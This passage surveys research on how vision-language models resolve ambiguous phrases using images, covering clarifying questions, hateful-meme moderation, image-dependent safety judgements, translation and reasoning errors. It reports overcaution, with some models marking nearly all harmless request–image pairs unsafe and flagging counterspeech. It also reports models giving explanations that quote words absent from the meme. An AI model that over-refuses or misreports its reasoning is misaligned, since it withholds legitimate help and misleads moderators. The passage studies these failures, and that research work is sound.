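Prompts and definitions leave the model unchanged, but it can also be trained on pairs of images that differ in one important detail. *CF-VLM* (2025) starts from a matching image and caption and builds two kinds of contrast. In a complete counterfactual pair, the image and the caption both change, so they still match but describe a different scene. In a minimal edit, one important detail of the image changes while the caption stays the same. The result is a hard negative, an example that the model must learn to score as a mismatch. Since almost everything else in the picture is unchanged, a general impression of the scene doesn't help the model detect the mismatch.

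This needs care with ambiguous phrases, because an ambiguous caption can match both images. "The chicken is ready to eat" fits a roast and a hungry hen, so treating the hen as a mismatch would train the model to discard a legitimate reading. The training text would have to be either a clear paraphrase of each reading, like those in Lee and colleagues' benchmark, or the ambiguous sentence with a question whose answer differs between the two pictures.

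Training that always rewards a model for following the image would likely make it rely too much on images. When Hua and colleagues strengthened a part of Qwen2.5-VL that favoured images, the model became much worse at reporting captions. Such training could have a similar effect, and it could worsen the errors that irrelevant photographs already cause. The training set would need some examples in which the model should ignore the image.

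Showing a model contrasting pictures when it answers, instead of during training, has mixed effects. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), models received an original picture and an altered version side by side, with neutral labels, and were asked to compare the detail that differed. This often helped when the difference was easy to compare directly, such as a count or a layout. In several domains, though, models still frequently gave the answer that is usually true of the object, and some models did so more often than when they saw only the altered picture.

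Another option is to put solved examples in the prompt. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that when a picture contradicts what is usual, models score 47.4 points lower on questions about direction and 42.0 points lower on questions about spatial relations. Examples can reduce such errors, but a model may also use them just to work out what kind of answer the task calls for. To check for this, the study includes plain drawn shapes, about which the model has no expectation to overcome.

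### When the picture leaves both readings open

All of these methods assume that one reading is right. If the photograph shows a bank branch on a riverside, both meanings of "bank" fit. A good listener would notice this, but a model that chooses either meaning is guessing.

The main set in *RACQUET* (Testoni, Plank and Fernández, 2024) has 500 questions about objects in real photographs. Each uses "the" for something that appears several times, such as "What color is the bus?" when there are three buses. The paper sorts answers into three classes. An explicit answer describes several buses or asks which one the person means. An implicit answer describes one but identifies it ("the bus in the middle is blue"), so the person can notice a misunderstanding. A high-risk answer describes one without identifying it ("the bus is red").

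Four people answered a sample of 25 questions, and 91 percent of their answers were explicit. Half of these asked a question and half described several objects. The best model, GPT-4o, was explicit 43.3 percent of the time, while the LLaVA models and Qwen-VL-Chat gave high-risk answers more than 79 percent of the time. The models' explicit answers were almost never questions. The models are from 2024 or earlier and the human sample is small, but the gap is wide.

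When Testoni and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o mentioned several candidate objects in 69 percent of its responses, yet no model explicitly acknowledged the ambiguity in its final answers more than 16.1 percent of the time. GPT-4o often noticed the ambiguity but left it out of its answer, so a prompt or training method that only improves detection would solve only part of the problem. When a model described a single object, it chose the largest or most central one about 77 percent of the time, compared with about half for random choice. The researchers had avoided questions in which one object stood out to them, so the models were following cues that the people asking would not have had in mind.

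Models sometimes use a stereotype to decide whom an ambiguous phrase refers to. For a second set, the researchers generated pictures of two people who differed in gender, ethnicity or disability, and asked questions such as "What is the emotional person wearing?" Nothing in the pictures showed which person was emotional. GPT-4o, LLaVA-34B and Molmo-7B mostly described one person without pointing out the ambiguity, usually the one a stereotype would suggest.

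### Recognising that a question is ambiguous

Noticing that a question is ambiguous is a separate skill from choosing a reading, and researchers can score it directly. In *Acknowledging Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions* (ICCV computer vision conference, 2025), Chen, Tseng and colleagues collected 5,500 questions about images and marked every region that each question could be about. They marked more than one region for 2,437 of them. Some of the questions come from blind people who photographed things and asked about them. If the ambiguity goes unnoticed, a person who asks "What is the cleaning product?" with two bottles in view could end up washing dishes with window cleaner.

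The models classified each question as ambiguous or unambiguous. About 44 percent of the questions were ambiguous, so a model that always answered "unambiguous" would score roughly 56 percent. The table shows each model's accuracy and, in brackets, how often it answered "ambiguous", both in percent.

| | Definition only | Step-by-step | Four-step guidance | Definition and two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
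| GPT-4o | 67.7 (63.5) | 69.6 (53.3) | 68.4 (46.8) | 60.0 (74.0) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.2 (79.1) | 63.8 (67.1) | 65.5 (59.0) | 53.6 (88.3) |
| InternVL2-76B | 55.0 (28.5) | 56.7 (27.9) | 54.9 (29.6) | 52.4 (36.8) |
| Molmo-7B | 38.5 (99.5) | 56.9 (48.1) | 45.7 (75.0) | 41.8 (100.0) |

When Chen and colleagues put a definition of ambiguity in the prompt, three of the four models found ambiguity far too often, and Molmo found it almost everywhere. The three-step prompt carries the same risk because it tells the model to look for an ambiguity. That instruction wouldn't hurt these models on a benchmark made up entirely of ambiguous items, but it would cause many errors in ordinary use. Their study was of unclear reference, so the effect on phrases with double meanings may be larger or smaller.

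Reasoning generally helped here, mainly by making the models less quick to answer "ambiguous". Giving the models two solved examples, one ambiguous and one not, made them all answer "ambiguous" more often and lowered accuracy for all but Molmo. Chen and colleagues described the example images in words because some models could not take several images, and this may have made the examples less useful.

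The models were even worse at locating the possible regions. The best system, Molmo combined with a tool that outlines objects, had a mean average precision of 24.3, where 100 means finding and outlining every region correctly. GLaMM always outlined a single region, although it can outline several. A model that cannot locate the alternatives would struggle to ask a helpful question about them.

### When asking is worth it

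People don't ask about every ambiguity, because questions take time. A simple calculation shows when a model should. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs L, and asking costs c in time and annoyance. Let p be the probability that the most likely reading is right, and a the probability that the model answers correctly after the user replies. Answering at once is better when

p > a − c / (1 + L)

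If the model always succeeds after a reply (a = 1), the penalty for an error equals the value of a right answer (L = 1), and the penalty for asking is 0.2, the threshold for answering without asking is 0.9. In the earlier bank example, the clearer photograph gave the river reading a probability of 0.83, so the model should ask. If the penalty for an error is ten times as large, as it might be with medicine bottles, the threshold is 0.98. Asking is less useful when the model often fails even after a reply. If it succeeds only 80 percent of the time, the threshold in the first case falls to 0.7, and the model should answer without asking.

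*AQuA* (2026) sorts questions into four levels of ambiguity, from 0 to 3. Before training on such questions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 98 percent at level 0, 2 percent at level 1, 1 percent at level 2 and 0 percent at level 3, as one would expect of a model that answers everything directly. After training, it tended to ask for clarification when ambiguity was high. For 100 level 3 questions, GPT-5 wrote a one-line hint that settled what each one meant. With the hints, the trained Qwen model answered 80 percent correctly and a trained InternVL3-2B answered 73 percent.

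These small models still got a fifth to a quarter of the questions wrong after hints removed the ambiguity, probably because they misread the picture. They may also do worse with real users. GPT-5 wrote each hint to settle the question, but a real user can only reply to what the model asked, and a poor question may get a useless reply.

### What counts as a good question

A model's clarifying questions are harder to judge than its final answers. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* (2025) trained a model called Ask-LLaVA to ask such questions. Volunteers rated samples of 100 questions from it, GPT-4V and GPT-4o, and found Ask-LLaVA's clearer and more reasonable. In one, the model asked whether the user wanted to know which major city a woman was sitting in. Confirming a likely meaning like this is easier for the user than rephrasing the original question. The comparison didn't test whether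 the models could detect ambiguity, because the prompt for the two GPT models stated that each user's question was ambiguous.

*AmbiSteer* (2026) instructs the model to "ask a clarifying question instead of answering" if the question is ambiguous, and leaves the model to decide whether it is. An automatic judge checks whether the response contains a genuine request for clarification that relates to the user's question. This standard is fairly loose. "Which of the two buses do you mean?" and "Could you be more specific about the bus?" would probably both pass, but only the first tells the user what is ambiguous.

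*Clarify or Answer* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train models to either ask a clarifying question or answer directly, has a stricter scale for questions. A question scores 0 if the reply would not change the final answer, 0.5 if it would still leave several plausible answers, and 1 if it would leave exactly one. The researchers used this scale to check their automatic reward against human judgement on 30 percent of their test set. They were the raters, and independent raters might be less generous. The scale also doesn't penalize unnecessary questions.

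Testoni and colleagues' volunteers provide a rough human baseline for how often to ask. About 45 percent of their answers were clarifying questions, and about as many described several objects. Giving every reading saves the user a turn and works well when there are only two or three. It gets unwieldy with more, and the ambiguous questions in Chen and colleagues' collection have four possible regions on average.

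A system that gives both readings must also keep them separate. *MRAG-Suite* (2025) examined 200 ambiguous queries put to systems that look up evidence before they answer. Responses commonly failed either by committing to one sense or by merging evidence for several senses into claims that none of the sources supported. A reader can recognise the first kind of failure as an answer to a different question, but may mistake a blend of senses for a fuller answer.

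A user's behaviour can sometimes resolve an ambiguity without a question to the user. *IRIS* (2026) uses saccades, or quick eye movements, to work out what a person is asking about. Ten people each wrote questions about the same 50 images. Two of them asked about a mug in a picture with two mugs, and two asked whether "the food" was healthy when the picture showed both apples and marshmallows. Knowing where each person looked could identify the mug or the food. It would help less with "I'm going to the bank", because someone looking at the river in a photograph may still be going to the bank branch beside it.

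## Where a wrong reading does harm: moderation, safety judgements and translation

A content-moderation system usually has to judge a post without asking the writer what they meant. If it misreads the post, it may remove a harmless joke or leave an attack online.

### Hateful memes

"Love the way you smell today" is a compliment above a picture of roses and an insult above a picture of a skunk. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce a set of 10,000 memes that Facebook built to test whether models combine captions with pictures. In this set, hate speech means an attack on people because of a characteristic such as religion, race or disability, so the skunk meme illustrates the problem but doesn't count as hate speech.

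For each hateful meme, annotators looked for a "benign confounder", the smallest change to the picture or caption that makes the meme harmless. In a meme with a picture of a skunk, replacing the skunk with roses gives an image confounder, and changing the caption to "skunks have a very particular smell" gives a text confounder. Sometimes a meme's meaning depends on an ambiguous word. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) describes a meme in which the word "blast", shown with a man in traditional dress, suggests an explosion and makes the meme a racist stereotype. With a picture of friends dancing at a party, "blast" means a good time.

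The annotators started from more than a million images posted in public groups in the United States. They discarded captions with slurs, because the words alone are enough to judge those cases, and rebuilt the rest on licensed stock photographs. Each finished meme took 27 minutes on average. In the test set, 50 percent of the memes are hateful, 20 percent are image confounders, 20 percent are text confounders, and 10 percent are unrelated harmless memes.

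In 2020, a model given only the caption scored 62.8 percent, one given only the picture scored 52.7 percent, and the best model given both, Visual BERT, scored 69.5 percent. People scored 84.7 percent.

The confounders make it hard, but not impossible, for a model to score well from the caption or the picture alone. A caption-only model that labelled every caption from a hateful meme as hateful and every other caption as harmless would be wrong only on the image confounders, and would score 80 percent. The caption-only model of 2020 scored far below that, but the figure matters when interpreting recent scores. In June 2026, *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues) raised the best reported accuracy from 79.9 to 82.0 percent with a model trained for the task, which is within three points of the human score.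 Pair accuracy, with each hateful meme matched to its confounder, would better show how much of that score depends on the pictures.

### What happens outside the familiar test

Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *FBHM*, wrote 500 memes using 25 techniques for expressing or opposing hatred, and made ten versions of each by changing only the group it refers to. GPT-5-mini scored 74.2 percent on the Hateful Memes test and 58.4 percent on the new one. Two thirds of the new test memes are hateful, so flagging everything would score 66.7 percent. Pixtral, an open model, scored 65.4 percent, apparently by flagging nearly everything. Its macro-F1, which averages a score for each of the two classes, was 41.5, close to the 40.0 that flagging everything would give.

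Models missed hateful memes that referred to a group by a code instead of its name, or that took the form of praise or sympathy. They also wrongly flagged memes that oppose hatred (counterspeech), because these contain hostile words next to the name of a group. A moderation system that did this would remove posts by people defending the group under attack.

Bhaskar and colleagues reduced the errors with steering vectors, like those that shifted models' answers about the blue strawberry. With vectors learned from 500 memes, Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 54.8 to 76.1 percent on the remaining memes. But the same four researchers made both sets from the same list of techniques, so some of the gain may come from learning how this test works. A new code absent from the 500 memes would be a harder case.

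As with "666", a reader who doesn't know a code can't work it out from the picture. In *MemeCULT-1K*, Dipto, Ahamed and Kabir (2026) tested how much such knowledge helps by asking thirteen models to explain 1,000 South Asian memes, with and without a short note on the cultural background. The note raised the average explanation score, which another model assigned, from 2.57 to 3.43 out of 5. It helped least when the model had misunderstood the language or a play on sounds. New posts don't come with such notes, so a moderation system needs to have the knowledge already. *Learn Before You Judge* (2026) presents a method that trains a model first on background knowledge and then on judging memes.

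General-purpose models have trouble with more ordinary memes too. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (Sharma and Patil, 2026) gave four models 354 memes about COVID-19 and asked only whether each was harmful. Claude Opus 4.6 classified 78.8 percent correctly, GPT-5.5 69.5 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 68.4 percent and Kimi K2.6 61.8 percent. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained on memes from the same collection reached 88.0 percent. Part of that gap probably arose because the trained model had seen thousands of examples of where the annotators drew the line, rather than because it understood memes better. The prompt given to the other models defined harmful content as anything that causes or could cause harm.

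Sharma and Patil also compiled 9,895 memes, each with a note on the smallest change that would reverse its label. One shows children holding game controllers with the caption "shoot them", and replacing the controllers with guns would make it a call for violence. The decisive detail was in the text for 76 percent of the memes, in the picture for 19 percent and in both for 5 percent. GPT-5.5 drafted the notes, and although other models and people checked them, a model biased towards text could have overstated how often the text was decisive. If the proportions are roughly right, a moderation system that mostly ignored pictures would still score well on average but consistently fail on a minority of posts.

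### The same request in a safe place and a dangerous one

Someone who sends an assistant a photograph and asks for tips on practising running needs ordinary advice if the photograph shows a clear path, and a warning if it shows the edge of a cliff. The model has to use the picture to understand what the person is about to do, even though the words mean the same in both cases and so aren't strictly ambiguous.

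Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Situational Safety*, built 1,960 pairs of a request and an image, half safe and half dangerous. In the 1,200 chat items, models responded as assistants, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer suited the situation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled 43.5 percent of the dangerous scenes correctly, Gemini 1.5 Pro 34.3 percent and GPT-4o 19.8 percent. All three were right in at least 94 percent of the safe scenes, mainly because they answered nearly everything. They did worse on household tasks for a robot, such as switching on a microwave with a knife inside, where Claude recognised 13.4 percent of the dangers. When Zhou and colleagues asked the models to judge safety explicitly, the models caught more dangers but also wrongly flagged more safe situations.

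Other models err almost entirely by calling harmless sentences unsafe. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can't See the Forest for the Trees*, asked nine models whether a sentence was safe given an image. "Print the first chapter" is unsafe if the picture shows a copyrighted book and harmless if the book is in the public domain. GPT-4V labelled 36.1 percent of the ordinary unsafe pairs safe and about 59 percent of the harmless pairs unsafe. Claude 3 labelled none of the ordinary unsafe pairs safe, but it labelled 98.9 percent of the harmless pairs unsafe. People were right about 90.7 percent of the unsafe pairs and 95.2 percent of the harmless ones. No model scored higher than 66.7 percent, the score for calling every pair unsafe, since 1,000 of the 1,500 pairs are unsafe.

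Telling four of the models to be harmless and answer safely barely changed their overall scores. It raised accuracy on unsafe pairs by 2 to 6 points and lowered it on harmless pairs by 1 to 8 points, so the models became more likely to treat a pair as unsafe but no better at telling the two kinds apart.

Newer models are considerably better at the chat items from 2024. Barrios and Barrios (2026) tested seven commercial models on these items in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* The table gives both kinds of error in percent, counting invalid replies as errors.

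| | Dangerous scenes missed | Safe scenes misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17.5 | 5.7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 20.7 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24.2 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 35.8 | 7.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36.5 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 38.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 50.3 | 18.2 |
| Rule based on image size | 28.3 | 7.0 |

The last row shows the accuracy of a rule that calls a scene dangerous if the longer side of the image exceeds 640 pixels. It was right 82.3 percent of the time, and only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly beat it. The rule works because Zhou and colleagues took their safe pictures from MS-COCO, whose photographs are small, and found the dangerous ones through a web search. On 88 pairs that Barrios and Barrios matched for size, the rule's accuracy fell to 50 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0 percent on those pairs and GPT-6.1 Sol 71.0 percent, close to their scores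 on the full set, so these models were probably not relying on size.

The improvement since 2024 is hard to measure exactly because the newer models had to label each scene safe or unsafe, and Zhou and colleagues had already found that models notice more dangers when asked about safety. Barrios and Barrios tested two small open models under ordinary conditions, where users don't ask about safety. In one test, a photograph showed a person standing on a railway track, and the request was for the best camera settings to capture moving trains. Both models explained shutter speeds without mentioning the track.

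Across 150 pairs of scenes, LFM2.5-VL-3B gave some kind of warning in 24.7 percent of its answers about dangerous scenes and 26.0 percent of those about safe ones. For Qwen3.5-2B the shares were 55.3 and 45.3 percent. Yet in about 92 percent of the pairs, each model gave "unsafe" a higher probability for the dangerous scene than for the safe one. Almost none of this difference showed in the answers users saw. Larger models may do better. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a test with longer conversations, reports that stronger models answer more cautiously when the danger is in a picture than when it is only in words.

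Real photographs also differ from the test, where half the scenes are dangerous. If one in a hundred were dangerous, Claude Opus 5.5 would, at the error rates in the table, raise about 0.8 justified alarms and 5.6 needless ones per hundred requests. About one alarm in eight would be right, so refusing to answer would be a poor response to an alarm. Giving the camera settings with a sentence about the track would barely inconvenience a photographer on the platform and might save one on the rails.

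### Choosing a word in another language

People who read a translation often can't read the original, so they can't tell that it was ambiguous. To translate "I'm going to the bank" into Chinese, a model must choose between 银行, a financial institution, and 河岸, the side of a river. Either word makes a fluent sentence, and only the picture shows which is right.

*Tackling Ambiguity with Images* (2022) introduced CoMMuTE, a test of exactly this choice. It has 155 English sentences with an ambiguous word, each with two pictures and two translations into French, German and Czech. The model doesn't have to write anything. For each picture, the test compares how well the model predicts the two translations, using perplexity:

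PPL(y) = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(yᵢ | source, image, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁))

Here y₁ to y_N are the tokens of the translation, and a lower perplexity means that the translation is more likely under the model. The answer counts as correct if the right translation has the lower perplexity. A model that ignores the picture scores 50 percent, as in other tests with two images per phrase.

The larger 3AM dataset from 2024 has about 26,000 English sentences with pictures and Chinese translations. *When Are Images Needed in Multimodal Machine Translation?* (2026) explains that the dataset's makers selected sentences with signs that a word had several senses, but didn't record whether the rest of the sentence already showed which sense was meant. The earlier sentence about depositing wages at the bank would qualify, although it needs no picture. The 2026 study therefore sorts sentences into those with no ambiguity,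 those whose ambiguity the text resolves and those that need the image.

That distinction helps explain why images long seemed almost useless for translation. According to the history in *ImgMT* (2026), early systems improved only marginally when given pictures, and many scored about the same with unrelated pictures. Later work found that pictures help mainly when the text is ambiguous or incomplete. If 5 percent of sentences need the picture, and it raises accuracy on those from 50 to 90 percent, the average over all sentences rises by only 2 points, which is hard to distinguish from noise in an ordinary translation score.

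*Vision-Grounded Machine Interpreting* (2025) measured how much pictures helped a speech translation system with three kinds of ambiguity. They greatly reduced errors on words with several senses, helped a little with grammatical gender and hardly affected ambiguous sentence structure. A written caption of the picture worked somewhat better than the picture itself. Misleading pictures cancelled the gain, but with irrelevant ones the system did no worse than with none. The result for structure fits the earlier finding that models handle word senses better, though a caption may also omit the detail that matters, such as which animal is flying in "a horse and a bird in a field".

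Two recent proposals try to use the picture only when it is needed. *VIDA* (2026), a set of 2,500 items that depend on the image, includes a prompt in which one model lists possible ambiguities and a second uses the picture to settle them, translates the sentence and states which ambiguity the picture resolved. If the sentence was already clear, the second model writes "N/A", which protects against finding double meanings everywhere. *When Are Images Needed in Multimodal Machine Translation?* trains a program to decide from the text alone whether to consult the image. This saves computing, but the program can miss an ambiguity that only the image would reveal. "I'm going to the bank" looks clear if "bank" is taken in its usual financial sense, and a program that reads it that way would never consult the photograph of the river.

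### How an early mistake carries through

When a model reasons in several steps, a wrong reading at the start becomes a premise for the rest. Let r be the probability that the model reads the input correctly, s the probability that it then reasons correctly, and g the probability that it reaches the right answer from a wrong reading. Then

accuracy = r × s + (1 − r) × g

With r = 0.8, s = 0.95 and g = 0, accuracy is 76 percent. Perfect reasoning (s = 1) would raise it only to 80 percent, while raising r to 0.95 would bring it to about 90 percent.

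*Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) found that 51.3 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, came from misreading the picture. After a misreading, the model's reasoning steps could be consistent with one another and still lead to a wrong answer.

Zhou and colleagues split the work on the household tasks between two copies of a model. The first had to find the detail that safety depended on, such as what is inside the microwave, and the second judged whether the task was safe. They then replaced the first copy's output with correct information to see how the results changed, which is stronger evidence than sorting errors by hand. The table shows the percentage of tasks judged correctly, where guessing would give 50.

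| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds the detail itself | 69.0 | 62.1 |
| People name the detail to check | 82.2 | 76.3 |
| People state what the detail shows | 87.1 | 83.6 |

Giving the models correct information at the start removed 58 percent of GPT-4o's errors and 57 percent of Claude's. Most of that gain came from knowing where to look. The other errors remained even when the models had the relevant fact, so they also made errors of judgement. Both models are from 2024, and current ones may have a different mix of errors.

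Models don't always make the mistake at the start, though. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) found that stopping a model's reasoning early could correct 32.35 percent of its perception errors. In those cases, the model could already give the right answer but lost it by continuing to reason. With an ambiguous phrase, this would mean that the model starts with the meaning the image supports and drifts back to the usual one as it writes more.

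Training can reduce such errors, but published comparisons need careful reading. *ThinkWise* (2026), which teaches models when to reason at length, sorted 200 failures per model by cause. The share caused by misperception fell by 8.4 percentage points and the share caused by reasoning that drifted away from the picture fell by 6.1, while the shares caused by logic and calculation errors rose by 5.9 and 8.5. Because these are shares of the remaining failures, when one falls another must rise, so the figures don't mean that the model became worse at arithmetic.

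A correct answer can also hide a wrong reading. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026) read the explanations that four older models gave for their verdicts on 500 Hateful Memes items. GPT-4o mini correctly called a racist meme hateful, but its explanation objected to a neutral phrase from the meme's template and ignored the words that made it racist. LLaVA-7B correctly flagged a misogynistic meme but quoted a phrase that appears nowhere in it. Both verdicts count as correct when measuring accuracy, and a moderator who read only the explanations would have found them plausible.

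LLaVA's error is easier to catch than GPT-4o mini's. A program that reads the text in an image could find that LLaVA's quotation was invented. GPT-4o mini's explanation would pass the same check because the words it cited were in the image. Exposing its error takes a second version of the meme with the racist phrase removed and the template left in place. If the model still called that version hateful, its first verdict would have been right by luck.
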